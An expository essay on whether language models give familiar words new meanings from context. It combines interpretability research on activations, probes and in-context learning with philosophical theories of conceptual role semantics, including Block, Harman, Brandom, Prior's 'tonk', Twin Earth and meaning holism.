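# Conceptual role semantics and whether language models can adopt context-defined meanings for familiar words

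## What does it mean for a language model to give a familiar word a new meaning?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. By training on a huge amount of text, it learns how people ordinarily use each word. For example, "strawberry" often appears near "jam" and "ripe" but rarely near "firmware". This learned pattern of use and association is the word's pretrained meaning. But people often use old words in new ways, and a model will encounter uses that its training text never contained. Since 2025, researchers have studied what happens inside a model when it does, drawing on conceptual role semantics, a family of philosophical theories on which a word's meaning depends on its role in thought and language.

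Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) begin *ICLR* (short for "In-Context Learning of Representations") with an example in which someone tells a model about a new product called strawberry. They write that the model would ideally alter its internal representation of the word, since it no longer refers to the fruit. It is hard to find out whether this happens, because the model may write fluently about strawberry's price and battery life while still representing the word as the fruit. The representation may also change without affecting anything the model writes.

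### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokeniser, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Researchers who study new uses of words tend to pick common words that are one token each, so that they have only one position to examine for each occurrence.

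The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (thousands of them in current models), using a table that it learned in training. This starting vector, the embedding, is the same for every occurrence of the token. The rest of the computation runs through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe these layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts:

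- Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each one before it, then adds to the residual stream a mixture of information from those positions, in proportion to the weights.
- A multilayer perceptron, a small network of an older and simpler kind, transforms the vector at each position separately.

Both parts add their output to whatever the channel already holds. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector for a token after layer L is therefore a plain sum:

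h(L) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L) + m(L)]

Here h(0) is the embedding, and a(k) and m(k) are the vectors that layer k's attention heads and perceptron add at that position. The vector h(L) is the token's activation at layer L. The model uses the last token's activation in the final layer to compute a probability for each possible next token.

The sum for "strawberry" always starts from the pretrained embedding, and whatever the prompt contributes is added to that, although a later layer can cancel part of the embedding. Only the attention heads can bring in context, because the perceptrons work on one position at a time, and the heads draw only on earlier positions. If a prompt opens with "Strawberry is a new phone", the activation for that first "Strawberry" therefore cannot reflect the phone, and a researcher has to look at a later occurrence.

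None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what each head and perceptron computes. The embedding for "strawberry" is therefore the same before and after the announcement, and in a new conversation the model has no information about the product. A change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone, with the weights frozen, is called in-context learning. Millière and Buckner give the example of a prompt with a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, which the model translates into French. If the model gives a word a new meaning in this way, that meaning exists in the activations and lasts as long as the prompt does. A word's context-defined meaning is the pattern of use that the prompt alone gives it. The term leaves open whether that pattern is a meaning in the full sense.

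### Why some change is certain

Older systems could not adjust a word's meaning to its context. They drew on the linguist J. R. Firth's idea that "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", and summarized all the contexts in which a word appeared across a body of text in one vector. As Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, this vector is static, so "bank" has the same one whether it means a riverbank or a bank on a high street. Present-day models also begin with a static vector, but from the first layer on, attention heads mix in information from the surrounding words, and the vectors for the two uses of "bank" become different.

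The activation for "strawberry" changes after the product announcement, but this is almost no evidence that the word has taken on a new meaning, because the activation would also change after a jam recipe or a bus timetable. Better evidence would be that the activation moves towards those of other product names and away from that of "raspberry" at each later mention, while the activations for unrelated words stay roughly the same.

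*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) measures such shifts with "context displacement vectors", which record how the other words in a list change a model's representation of a given word, on the provisional assumption that the change encodes what the words have in common. Over longer texts, context can shift some representations much more than others. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then gave the model a pre-written conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. Answers to general questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", roughly kept their positions along the direction, but the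 factual and non-factual answers to questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", switched sides.

A movement along a direction is only as informative as the reasons for thinking that the direction represents what its label says. In the same experiments, the direction that Lampinen and colleagues first found also flipped when they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. It may have tracked which answer the situation called for, and matched the facts only because models usually have to answer truthfully. They then fitted a new direction that held steady on opposite day, and it still flipped in the consciousness conversation.

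### Drawing a picture of many dimensions

Another approach assumes less. It compares the positions of the words' representations with one another, without choosing a direction in advance. Park and colleagues average a word's activations at one layer over all its occurrences in the most recent part of the prompt, usually the last 50 tokens. This average is the word's class-mean vector. Sixteen words give sixteen points in a space with thousands of dimensions, which cannot be plotted directly.

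Principal component analysis reduces the points representing the words to a two-dimensional map. This is like turning an object under a lamp until its shadow is as broad as possible. The method finds the direction along which the points spread out most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest spread among those at right angles to the first. Each word's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the map.

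A map of the first two principal components leaves out information. Two words that differ only along the third component appear at the same point, and any structure in the third and fourth components is invisible. The method also ranks directions only by how widely the data spread along them, whether or not the model uses those directions. Park and colleagues concede that such pictures can mislead, and they support theirs with numerical measures.

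### Output, encoding and use

People can easily confuse three questions when they ask whether "strawberry" has a new meaning for a model. Does the model's output follow the new use? Do its activations encode the new use? Does that encoding help produce the output?

Output is the easiest to test. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another, using 870 ordered pairs drawn from 30 words. In their example, the model is told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and must complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average across the pairs, the probability of the redefined word (such as "letter") rose from 0% to 59%, and the probability of the ordinary word (such as "mouse") fell from 18% to 2%.

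That is a large effect, and priming cannot fully explain it. Models tend to favour tokens that already appear in the prompt, but the instruction contains both words and only one of them became more likely. Even so, Goworek and Dubossarsky decline to conclude that the model's representation of the word changed. Their instruction tells the model how to read a word, but they test which word it writes, so a model could pass by adopting a rule for writing. One of the alternative wordings they tried on a smaller set of pairs told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. The overall pattern of completions was much the same, which makes it harder to treat completions as a measure of interpretation.

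An older philosophical argument supports considering more than a system's output. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like an intelligent adult by looking up its replies. A large team of researchers has stored a good answer to everything anyone might ask it. Millière and Buckner report that most philosophers deny such a machine is intelligent, because how a system arrives at its answers matters as well as what the answers are.

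Encoding concerns what a researcher can read off the activations, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover some property from them. If a probe can use the activation for "strawberry" to classify the prompt as being about a gadget or a dessert, the activation carries that information. The probe has to be simple because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an elaborate one may compute the property itself from incidental features, in which case its success reveals more about the probe than about the model. Since a model's output may not match what its activations encode, researchers have to specify whether semantic override, in which a context-defined meaning takes precedence over the pretrained one, occurs in the model's behaviour or in its representations.

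To find out whether a model uses the information it encodes, a researcher has to delete that information, or swap in the activation from a different prompt, and see whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes tests on image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from the parts of the image that showed the objects, yet swapping those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related gap in language models, where many of the features that a probe relied on reflected what the model did but did not cause it. An unchanged output after a deletion doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the model may have a second copy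 of it or another way to reach the same answer.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. Otherwise it is inert there, even if a probe can read it. A representation is flexibly deployable, a stricter standard, if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. For "strawberry", this seems close to what people ordinarily expect of someone who has learned the new use. That person can judge whether a strawberry would fit in a pocket or need charging, and not merely repeat the announcement.

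### Why the results need a theory of meaning

If the output follows the new use, the activations encode that use, and the output depends on the encoding, philosophers of cognitive science would have good grounds to call the encoding a representation. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four jointly sufficient conditions for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; doing so enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up when circumstances vary a little; and the state is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates by it, but not when they can only use it to wipe up a spill, even if the map is accurate.

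But Yetman deliberately leaves open whether a model's representations amount to concepts or understanding, and whether they are about the world or only about text. Someone could accept that a model represents "strawberry" as a product name and still deny that the word's meaning has changed for the model. Further measurements can't settle this disagreement without an account of what a meaning is.

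Theories of meaning differ over what counts as giving a word a new meaning. If a word's meaning is the thing it stands for, then "strawberry" changes its meaning only when it comes to stand for the product, and a rearrangement of vectors is at most a sign of that change. According to conceptual role semantics, a change in the word's role in inference, perception and action can itself be a change of meaning, so activations that cause such a change are directly relevant. The theory appeals to experimenters because they can control a word's role in a prompt and measure the effects.

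The strawberry product is an imperfect test case, though, because people have long named companies and gadgets after fruit, such as Apple and BlackBerry. A model could treat "strawberry" as another such name and learn little that is new. A cleaner test would use words in a pattern that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Park and colleagues construct one by placing ordinary words at random on a hidden graph and having the model predict the next word in a walk from neighbour to neighbour. The only new thing to learn about "apple" in this task is which words lie next to it on the graph.

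## What does conceptual role semantics say a meaning is?

Whether a word's place among its neighbours on a graph could be all or part of its meaning depends on which features of the word's use give it its meaning. For conceptual role semantics, Park and colleagues cite *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block, 1998), an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher who imagined the lookup machine. Block defines a representation's meaning as its role in an agent's mental life, which includes perceiving, reasoning and deciding what to do. The role covers what the representation would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

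A word's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter to inference, decisions and the like. If happy thoughts strengthened the immune system, that effect would not be part of their meaning. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, explains the restriction by comparing words with herring. A herring's culinary role consists of the causes and effects that have to do with human dining. Even if herring occasionally amuse penguins, that is not part of their culinary role.

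Conceptual role semantics is about what it is about speakers that gives their words any meaning at all, rather than what particular words mean. A dictionary may define an apple as a round fruit, and the theory is about what makes that definition right. One reason to look for the answer in how words are used is that people learn many words without definitions. Block's example is Newtonian mechanics. Nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" except in terms of one another, and students learn them together by solving problems with them.

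### Sellars and Harman

*Inferentialism, Australian-Style* traces the approach to Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s and Wilfrid Sellars in the 1950s. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars compared using a language to playing chess, where a piece is a bishop because of how players may move it, regardless of what it is made of. A speaker enters the game by responding to a ripe tomato with "This is red", makes a move within it by going from "This is red" to "This is coloured", and leaves it by going from "I shall now raise my hand" to raising their hand. On this view, saying that the German word "rot" means red is saying that it has the role in German that "red" has in English.

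Gauker (2025), in an essay on Sellars and Donald Davidson, objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. They might be things speakers tend to do or things they are allowed or obliged to do, and later versions of the theory differ on this.

Gilbert Harman set out a psychological version in "Conceptual Role Semantics" (1982) and restated it five years later. The University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics* includes the four claims that open the restatement:

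1. The meaning of a linguistic expression depends on the concepts and thoughts that people can use it to express.
2. The content of a thought depends on the concepts that make it up.
3. The content of a concept depends on its functional role in a person's psychology.
4. That role includes relations to things in the world, even things in the past and future.

The second claim is needed because most sentences and thoughts have no regular use. Harman's example is the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola. Hardly anyone has ever had a use for this belief, but it still has a definite content, which it gets from concepts that do have regular uses.

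Harman also thinks that the basic use of symbols is in thinking and that communication is secondary. In a revised version of the essay in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (Harman, 1999), he describes someone who invents a notation to solve a problem and never shows it to anybody. We could properly say that this person meant something by a given symbol. If so, one person can give a symbol a meaning without a community that uses it.

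### The clearest case: "and"

Logicians describe the use of "and" with two kinds of rule. An introduction rule gives the conditions for arriving at a sentence that contains the word, and an elimination rule gives what follows from such a sentence. If A and B are any two sentences, and "⊢" means that the sentence on the right follows from whatever is on the left, the rules are:

- Introduction: A, B ⊢ A and B
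- Elimination: A and B ⊢ A, and also A and B ⊢ B

Someone who believes that the shop is open, and separately that it sells apples, can introduce "and" by inferring "the shop is open and it sells apples". From that sentence, anyone who accepts it can infer either claim, which eliminates "and". Other uses of "and" follow from these two inferences. For example, to get from "A and B" to "B and A", a person eliminates "and" twice, to get A and B separately, then introduces it with the two in the other order.

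Harman states the rules in psychological terms. A person has the concept of conjunction if they can combine two thoughts into a third such that the two obviously and immediately imply the third, and the third implies each of them. If one thought immediately implies another for a person, and they accept the first and consider the second, they are strongly disposed to accept the second too, unless they give up the first. Other factors can override this disposition.

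According to the theory, these rules are all there is to the meaning of "and". If a tribe used the sound "blick" by the same rules, "blick" would mean "and". Harman accepts this only conditionally, because perception may also contribute to logical concepts. For example, you can apparently see that Pierre is not in the café, which may matter to the concept of negation. But Harman finds it plausible that "and" means something different in quantum logic, where the rules of inference are different.

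### Can any set of rules create a meaning?

If following some rules is enough to mean "and", it looks as though anyone can create a meaning by writing down rules. Arthur Prior attacked this idea in *The Runabout Inference-Ticket* (1960) with an invented connective, "tonk", which has these rules:

- Introduction: A ⊢ A tonk B
- Elimination: A tonk B ⊢ B

From "Apples are fruit", the introduction rule lets us infer "Apples are fruit tonk the moon is made of cheese". The elimination rule then lets us infer "The moon is made of cheese". In a language with "tonk", every sentence follows from every other. Button (2015) remarks in *Knot and Tonk* that logicians can study languages that contain "tonk", but that we must refuse to add it to the languages we use. Prior concluded that rules can't create a meaning, and that a word must already have a meaning before anyone can ask whether the inferences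 that involve it are valid.

Nuel Belnap replied in *Tonk, Plonk and Plink* (1962) that rules can define a connective, provided that they license no new inferences among the sentences the language already had. The rules may still license inferences to and from sentences that contain the new word. Logicians call such an addition a conservative extension. "Tonk" fails the test because it newly licenses the inference from "Apples are fruit" to "The moon is made of cheese", and neither sentence contains "tonk". "And" passes, roughly because anyone who introduces "A and B" and then eliminates it only gets back something they already had.

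Belnap also considered whether a connective's rules determine a single role. Suppose "and*" has the same rules as "and". From "A and B" we can derive A and B separately, and from those we can derive "A and* B". The same steps work in reverse, so the two words are interchangeable. His connective "plonk" has only one rule, B ⊢ A plonk B. In ordinary logic, both "A or B" and "If A then B" follow from B, so the rule doesn't determine which of these "plonk" means, if either.

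Whether "tonk" causes trouble also depends on the rest of the language. Romero Rodríguez explains that the trouble arises when the consequence relation is transitive, meaning that inferences can be chained together. Belnap had already noted that the rules could be compatible with other kinds of consequence. *Talking with Tonkers* disputes the consensus that "tonk" refutes unrestricted inferentialism, the view that any collection of inference rules can give an expression a meaning and that the rules which do so are automatically valid. One defense of that view is that if people really reasoned with "tonk", this would change the role of all their other sentences too. When they said "The moon is made of cheese", they might not be making the false claim that we would make with those words.

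The introduction rule for "tonk" is one of the rules for "or", and its elimination rule is one of the rules for "and". Someone who still arrived at "or" sentences in the old way, but started drawing conclusions from them as if "or" were "and", would have turned "or" into "tonk". The two patterns of use are harmless separately but not together. So, at least for logical words, adopting a new use can require a speaker to suspend part of the old one.

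### An ordinary word: "apple"

No pair of rules can specify the whole role of "apple" the way the rules above specify the role of "and". Part of its role is inferential: if something is an apple, it is a fruit, it grew on a tree and it probably has a core. But people also recognize apples by sight, smell and taste, and their beliefs about apples affect what they do, such as reaching for one when hungry.

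Harman expects the relative importance of perception and inference to vary from word to word. Colour concepts depend heavily on perception, but they also have inferential connections. For example, green can be a sign that fruit is unripe, and nothing is red and green in the same place at the same time. Inference matters more for concepts of number and shape. A theoretical term such as "quark" may have no role in perception, unless physicists perceive quarks in certain pictures or diagrams.

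In another encyclopedia entry, which the University of Hong Kong also excerpts, Block raises the worry that logical connectives such as "and" are a poor model for concepts in general, because most concepts pick out objects in the world. Jerry Fodor made a version of this objection to theories that treat a sentence's meaning as a set of procedures for handling symbols. Suppose the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" were a list of steps for looking the sentence up in a New York library. Following the steps would yield more words, and nothing in the procedure would make those words about Napoleon. The same objection would apply to a word whose whole role consisted of links to other words. Harman and Block both reply to it, but they disagree about where a conceptual role ends.

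### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) sharpens the problem with a thought experiment. In it, a planet called Twin Earth is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but a different chemical, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". A person on Earth who knows no chemistry has a duplicate on Twin Earth, identical particle for particle (ignoring the water in their bodies). The word "water" has the same role inside both heads, since it figures in the same inferences and leads to the same movements. But the person on Earth uses it to refer to H2O, and the duplicate uses it to refer to XYZ.

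If a word's meaning determines what it refers to, then the two people mean different things by "water", even though everything inside their heads is the same. So the word's role inside the head can't be its whole meaning. In Block's summary, meaning cannot both be in the head and determine reference.

Block's solution is to divide meaning into two factors. The internal factor is conceptual role, which stops roughly at the skin, with stimulation of the senses at one end and bodily movement at the other. Block calls this narrow meaning. The external factor relates words to what they refer to, and some other theory, perhaps a causal theory of reference, has to explain it. Narrow meaning still has a part in fixing what a word refers to, because together with a context it yields a referent. It works like a mathematical function:

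- narrow meaning of "water", on Earth → H2O
- narrow meaning of "water", on Twin Earth → XYZ

The word "I" is a more familiar example. Two people who say "I am ill" follow the same rule, that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but they refer to different people.

Block argues that psychology needs the internal factor even though it doesn't settle reference. Suppose the twins' trousers are on fire and each is standing beside a swimming pool. Each thinks "Water, thank God, puts out fires" and jumps in. It would be strange if the explanations of why they jumped had nothing in common merely because the pools contain different liquids. The internal factor also distinguishes between thoughts that have the same reference. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" are about the same man, but someone may believe one without believing the other.

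Fodor accused Block of a fallacy of subtraction. Just as redness without colour is not a kind of redness, what remains of meaning without its relation to the world may not be meaning. Block replies that this is a dispute about a word. He needs only the claim that the internal factor is an aspect of meaning or helps to determine it, and he accepts calling it a "narrow determinant of meaning" instead. This defence is reasonable, but it means that, by Block's own account, establishing a word's internal role does not establish everything about what the word means.

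Harman needs no second factor because he counts a concept's connections to the world as part of its role. Part of what makes something the concept of red, for example, is its involvement in the perception of red objects, and the role includes those objects as well as the perceiver's reaction. Block calls such roles "long-armed" and his own "short-armed". On Harman's theory, the twins' words already differ in role, because one is connected to H2O and the other to XYZ.

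This account seems to give the wrong result when a speaker travels. An astronaut from Earth splashes down in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home "Surrounded by water". Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false, but the astronaut's perceptions and actions at that moment involve XYZ, which might suggest that "water" now refers to XYZ and that the message is true. Harman therefore ties the role to the speaker's normal context, which is still Earth. He also includes the role that "elm" has in the minds of experts, to explain how people who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms.

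Block suspects that these additions are just a theory of reference under another name. I can refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation about him, even if I misunderstood most of it. To allow for this, Harman would have to include in the role a chain of speakers that goes back to Aristotle. The part of Harman's role that lies inside the speaker is the same as Block's internal factor. If the part outside amounts to a familiar theory of reference, the two views differ only in wording. This seems right for words in settled use. The views may still describe a changing word differently, since Block can hold that one factor has changed and the other has not.

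### Dispositions or norms?

Harman and Block agree that roles are a matter of psychology. For Block, a symbol in someone's head means "if … then" because of how it interacts with other symbols. Suppose a person has stored "If Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal". Adding "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", and adding "Felix is not an animal" tends to produce "Felix is not a cat". Block wants to describe these causal tendencies without mentioning meaning, because an account of meaning that relied on meaning would be circular.

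Hartry Field made this kind of theory precise by using probabilities. Two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for a person if and only if, for every other sentence C,

P(A | C) = P(B | C)

where P(A | C) is how strongly the person would believe A given C. The definition is exact, but no human reasoner could live up to it. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence would require a billion conditional probabilities. Block concludes that any theory of this sort is about reasoning very far removed from the real thing, and that theorists have a choice to make. Either roles are idealized or they include all the mistakes that people regularly make, such as the gambler's belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely.

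Mistakes are a serious difficulty for theories based on dispositions. Block illustrates this with an example from Saul Kripke, in which someone says that 57 + 65 = 5. They may mean addition by "+" and have made an error, or they may mean a different function, one that agrees with addition everywhere except here, and have answered correctly. Their answer doesn't show which function they mean. Critics argue that their dispositions to correct themselves don't settle it either, because two people could also share all those dispositions and still mean different functions.

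The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* calls philosophers such as Block and Harman naturalists and contrasts them with normativists, the best known of whom is Robert Brandom. Brandom agrees that meaning comes from use, and in *Lecture 1* he maintains that only the use of declarative sentences gives them their content. But in *Making It Explicit* (1994) he describes use in terms of what speakers are committed and entitled to. Someone who calls an animal a vixen is committed to its being a mammal, even if they never think of it, and is not entitled to call it male. Other speakers keep track of these commitments, and can challenge a claim and ask for reasons.

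Brandom contrasts a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may respond just as reliably, but it lacks the concept because it doesn't treat the squawk as a reason for anything or as ruling anything out.

The account can then easily describe an error as a use that conflicts with the speaker's commitments. However, it relies on notions such as commitment and entitlement, which a naturalist would want to explain in other terms. Harman's private notation is also harder for it to explain, because nobody else is there to hold the inventor to any commitments.

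### What a word with a new role would need

In Block's example of a familiar word taking on a new role, you move to a town where people speak a dialect of English in which "chair" and "chase" have swapped meanings. You might keep thinking in your old dialect and consciously swap the words whenever you talk to the neighbours. Or you might adjust so thoroughly that hearing "chair" immediately makes you think of running after something. Block holds that "chair" has taken over the conceptual role of "chase" for you only in the second case. In the first, the word keeps its usual role, even though you could say all the same things to the neighbours.

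The internal factor changes only if the new use affects the processes by which a person understands the word and reasons with it. In the town, the external factor presumably changes too, because "chair" comes to refer to chases. But Block leaves open which roles can go with which references. Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked why there couldn't be a sentence with the inferential role of "Water is greenish" that is true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that nothing in the theory rules this out. A word's internal role could therefore change while its reference stayed the same, and a two-factor theorist would have to say that only part of its meaning had changed.

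Harman would require more, because he counts a word's connections to the world as part of its role. A newcomer who has learned the new use of "chair" should be able to spot a chase and call it a "chair", and to start running when asked for one. These connections also have to become normal for the newcomer. A single afternoon in the town might not be enough, just as one splashdown was not enough to change what the astronaut meant by "water". Harman's private notation suggests that a deliberate decision can sometimes work faster, at least when the person making it already has the concept the symbol will express.

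For Brandom, the crucial fact would be how speakers treat one another. If the newcomer says "chair", the townspeople will hold them to a claim about a chase, whatever goes on in the newcomer's head. Back home, a speaker who used "chair" this way would be making a mistake, unless their listeners had agreed to the new use. But a usage can also spread until it is no longer a mistake. Block counts the question of how to distinguish correcting an old practice from changing to a new one among the open problems of the whole framework.

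## If a word's role changes, has its meaning changed?

People learn new things about apples without changing what they mean by "apple". Someone who reads that apple pips can release cyanide will draw new conclusions about pips, and may stop chewing them, but few of us would say that "apple" now means something else to them. Conceptual role theorists have trouble explaining why the meaning stays the same, since the word's role has changed. They need to say which changes of role change a word's meaning and which change only what people believe.

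### How one new belief could change every meaning

A well-known argument concludes that they can't draw this line:

1. Some of the inferences that involve a word are part of its meaning.
2. There is no principled difference between those inferences and the rest.
3. So all the inferences that involve a word are part of its meaning.

If that is right, the belief about cyanide changes the meaning of "apple" by adding an inference. It also changes the meanings of "pip" and "cyanide", which appear in the same inference, and then the meanings of words connected to those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example of a chain from "squirrel" through "animal" and "koala" to "Australia". Meaning holism is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another in this way, so a change in one changes all the others.

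Holism has strange consequences. Suppose you used to believe that dogs are good pets and now believe that they aren't. If holism is true, then strictly speaking you haven't changed your mind, because "dog" and "pet" no longer mean what they did. Two people who differ over one belief mean different things by all their words, so they can't really disagree. Reasoning to a new conclusion also becomes suspect, since the conclusion would change the meanings of the words in the premises. Some holists accept these consequences as strictly true and try to explain why we seem to communicate anyway.

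Holism would also make experiments on new uses of words pointless, because any prompt that taught a model something, whether about apples or about Australia, would give "apple" a new meaning.

### Quine and the missing dividing line

The natural response is to reject the second premise. That apples are fruit seems to be part of what "apple" means, whereas the cyanide seems to be just a fact about apples. Philosophers call a sentence analytic if its meaning alone makes it true, and synthetic if its truth also depends on the world. A theorist who accepts this distinction can say that only a word's analytic inferences make up its meaning.

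But Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that the distinction is ill founded. Take "No bachelor is married". If we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", we get "No unmarried man is married", which is true by logic alone. This explanation of analyticity relies on the notion of a synonym, which Quine called "no less in need of clarification". When he tried to explain synonymy, he kept arriving back at analyticity. *Quine's Two Dogmas*, an MIT philosophy course handout, describes the result as a tight circle of definitions that includes analyticity, meaning, synonymy and necessity.

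Forty years later, Fodor and Lepore's *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* used Quine's conclusion to present conceptual role theorists with a dilemma. The first option is that a word's meaning is its whole inferential role. But the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. This principle, called compositionality, helps explain how we understand phrases we have never heard before. Someone might think that brown cows are dangerous, but not that cows or brown things in general are. They would infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or from "cow". The role of the phrase therefore seems to depend on more than the roles of its parts, and if meanings are compositional and roles are not, meanings can't be roles.

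Suppose instead that a word's meaning is only its role in analytic inferences, which are valid in virtue of meaning. These inferences are compositional. For example, "brown cow" implies "animal" because "cow" does. But this view needs the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, which Quine attacked. It also risks being circular, because it explains meaning in terms of inferences that are themselves defined by meaning.

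Fodor and Lepore observe that their dilemma also undermines the argument for holism. If the analytic-synthetic distinction is sound, premise 2 is false, and if it isn't, compositionality rules out premise 1. They add that the argument is a slippery slope in any case, because the lack of a sharp principle for sorting inferences doesn't show that all inferences belong in the same category.

Philosophers have replied to both halves of the dilemma. Block answered a parallel example, in which people infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, though they wouldn't infer this about pets or fish in general. He proposed that "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" is part of the role of "pet". By the same reasoning, "is dangerous if it's brown" could be part of the role of "cow", and the role of "brown cow" would then follow from the roles of its parts. Anyone who excludes such inferences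 from the role of "cow" is already assuming that holism is false.

Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, defends the option of counting only some inferences towards a word's meaning. He argues that anyone who believes in determinate meanings must accept that some inferences are analytic. If "dog" and "shmog" were synonyms for some speaker, then "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" would be true for that speaker because of meaning alone. Fodor and Lepore use this example in *Holism* (1992), so they can hardly claim that Quine proved there are no analytic inferences.

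Boghossian also denies that the inferences that give a word its meaning have to be analytic. Suppose that nobody could mean what we mean by "rattling" unless they were prepared to infer that rattling things are dangerous. Speakers would then have to treat the inference as valid, but that wouldn't make it valid, since plenty of rattling things are harmless. So a theorist can say that certain inferences determine a word's meaning without claiming that they are valid because of that meaning.

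I think this answers the charge that the theory depends on analytic truths.

The theorist still has no list of the inferences that give a word its meaning, and Boghossian concedes that nobody had come close to providing one. He also accepts that the theory would fail if there were no fact about which inferences do this, but he thinks that critics who start by claiming there is no such fact are assuming what they need to prove.

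Another way to avoid holism is to deny that every change in a word's use changes its meaning. Use might determine meaning even though many slightly different uses determine the same one, just as a student's exam mark can go up by a point without changing the grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the strong form of holism assumes this can't happen. But anyone who takes this view has to say which changes in use do change the meaning, which is about as hard as producing Boghossian's list.

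### Could meanings be merely similar?

Many holists, including Harman and Block, reply that people don't need to mean exactly the same thing by a word to communicate. On this view, change of meaning is a matter of degree. Learning about the cyanide changes what you mean by "apple", but so slightly that you and your former self can still be said to agree about apples.

This similarity is hard to explain. You and I might mean something similar by "cat" because we both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But we share those beliefs only if we mean the same thing by "mammal" and "pet", and a holist denies that we do. Block can avoid this problem because his theory treats reference as a separate factor. He can match our beliefs by what they are about, then count how many we share.

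Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, doubt that similarity would be enough even if someone could define it. Being comatose on your deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true if Nixon is only comatose. Wanting a diamond doesn't give anyone a reason to buy something similar to a diamond. When we explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, we usually assume that the belief and the desire are about exactly the same thing. More basically, they object that any two things are similar in some respect, so a theorist has to specify which respect matters.

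### From roles to distances

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a geometrical answer, which Fodor and Lepore call state-space semantics. A biological or artificial neural network responds to an input with a pattern of activity across its units. If each unit's activity is a coordinate, the pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. For Churchland, a representation's content is its position in this space, and the closer two representations are, the more similar their content. In NETtalk, an artificial network that learned to convert written letters into speech sounds, the patterns for a hard "c" and for "k" were close together, and vowels and consonants formed separate groups.

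Fodor and Lepore object that positions can be compared only within a single space. Suppose you think of Nebraska as a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that mine lacks, so it is unclear what it would mean for our concepts of Nebraska to be close. To match up our spaces, we would first have to decide which of our dimensions have the same meaning. In their 1992 book, they call this "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

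Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, showed how to compare two networks without matching their dimensions. Their method has three steps:

- Give both networks the same inputs, and record the point that each input produces in each network.
- Within each network, measure the distance between every pair of points. For m inputs, this gives m(m − 1)/2 distances.
- Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

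The method compares how each network arranges the items relative to one another. If the distance in one network is 2 from "apple" to "pear", 8 from "apple" to "hammer" and 9 from "pear" to "hammer", and the corresponding distances in a network with a different number of units are 1, 4 and 4.5, the correlation is 1, because the second set of distances is the first divided by two. Rotating, shifting or mirroring all the points in one network doesn't change the correlation either.

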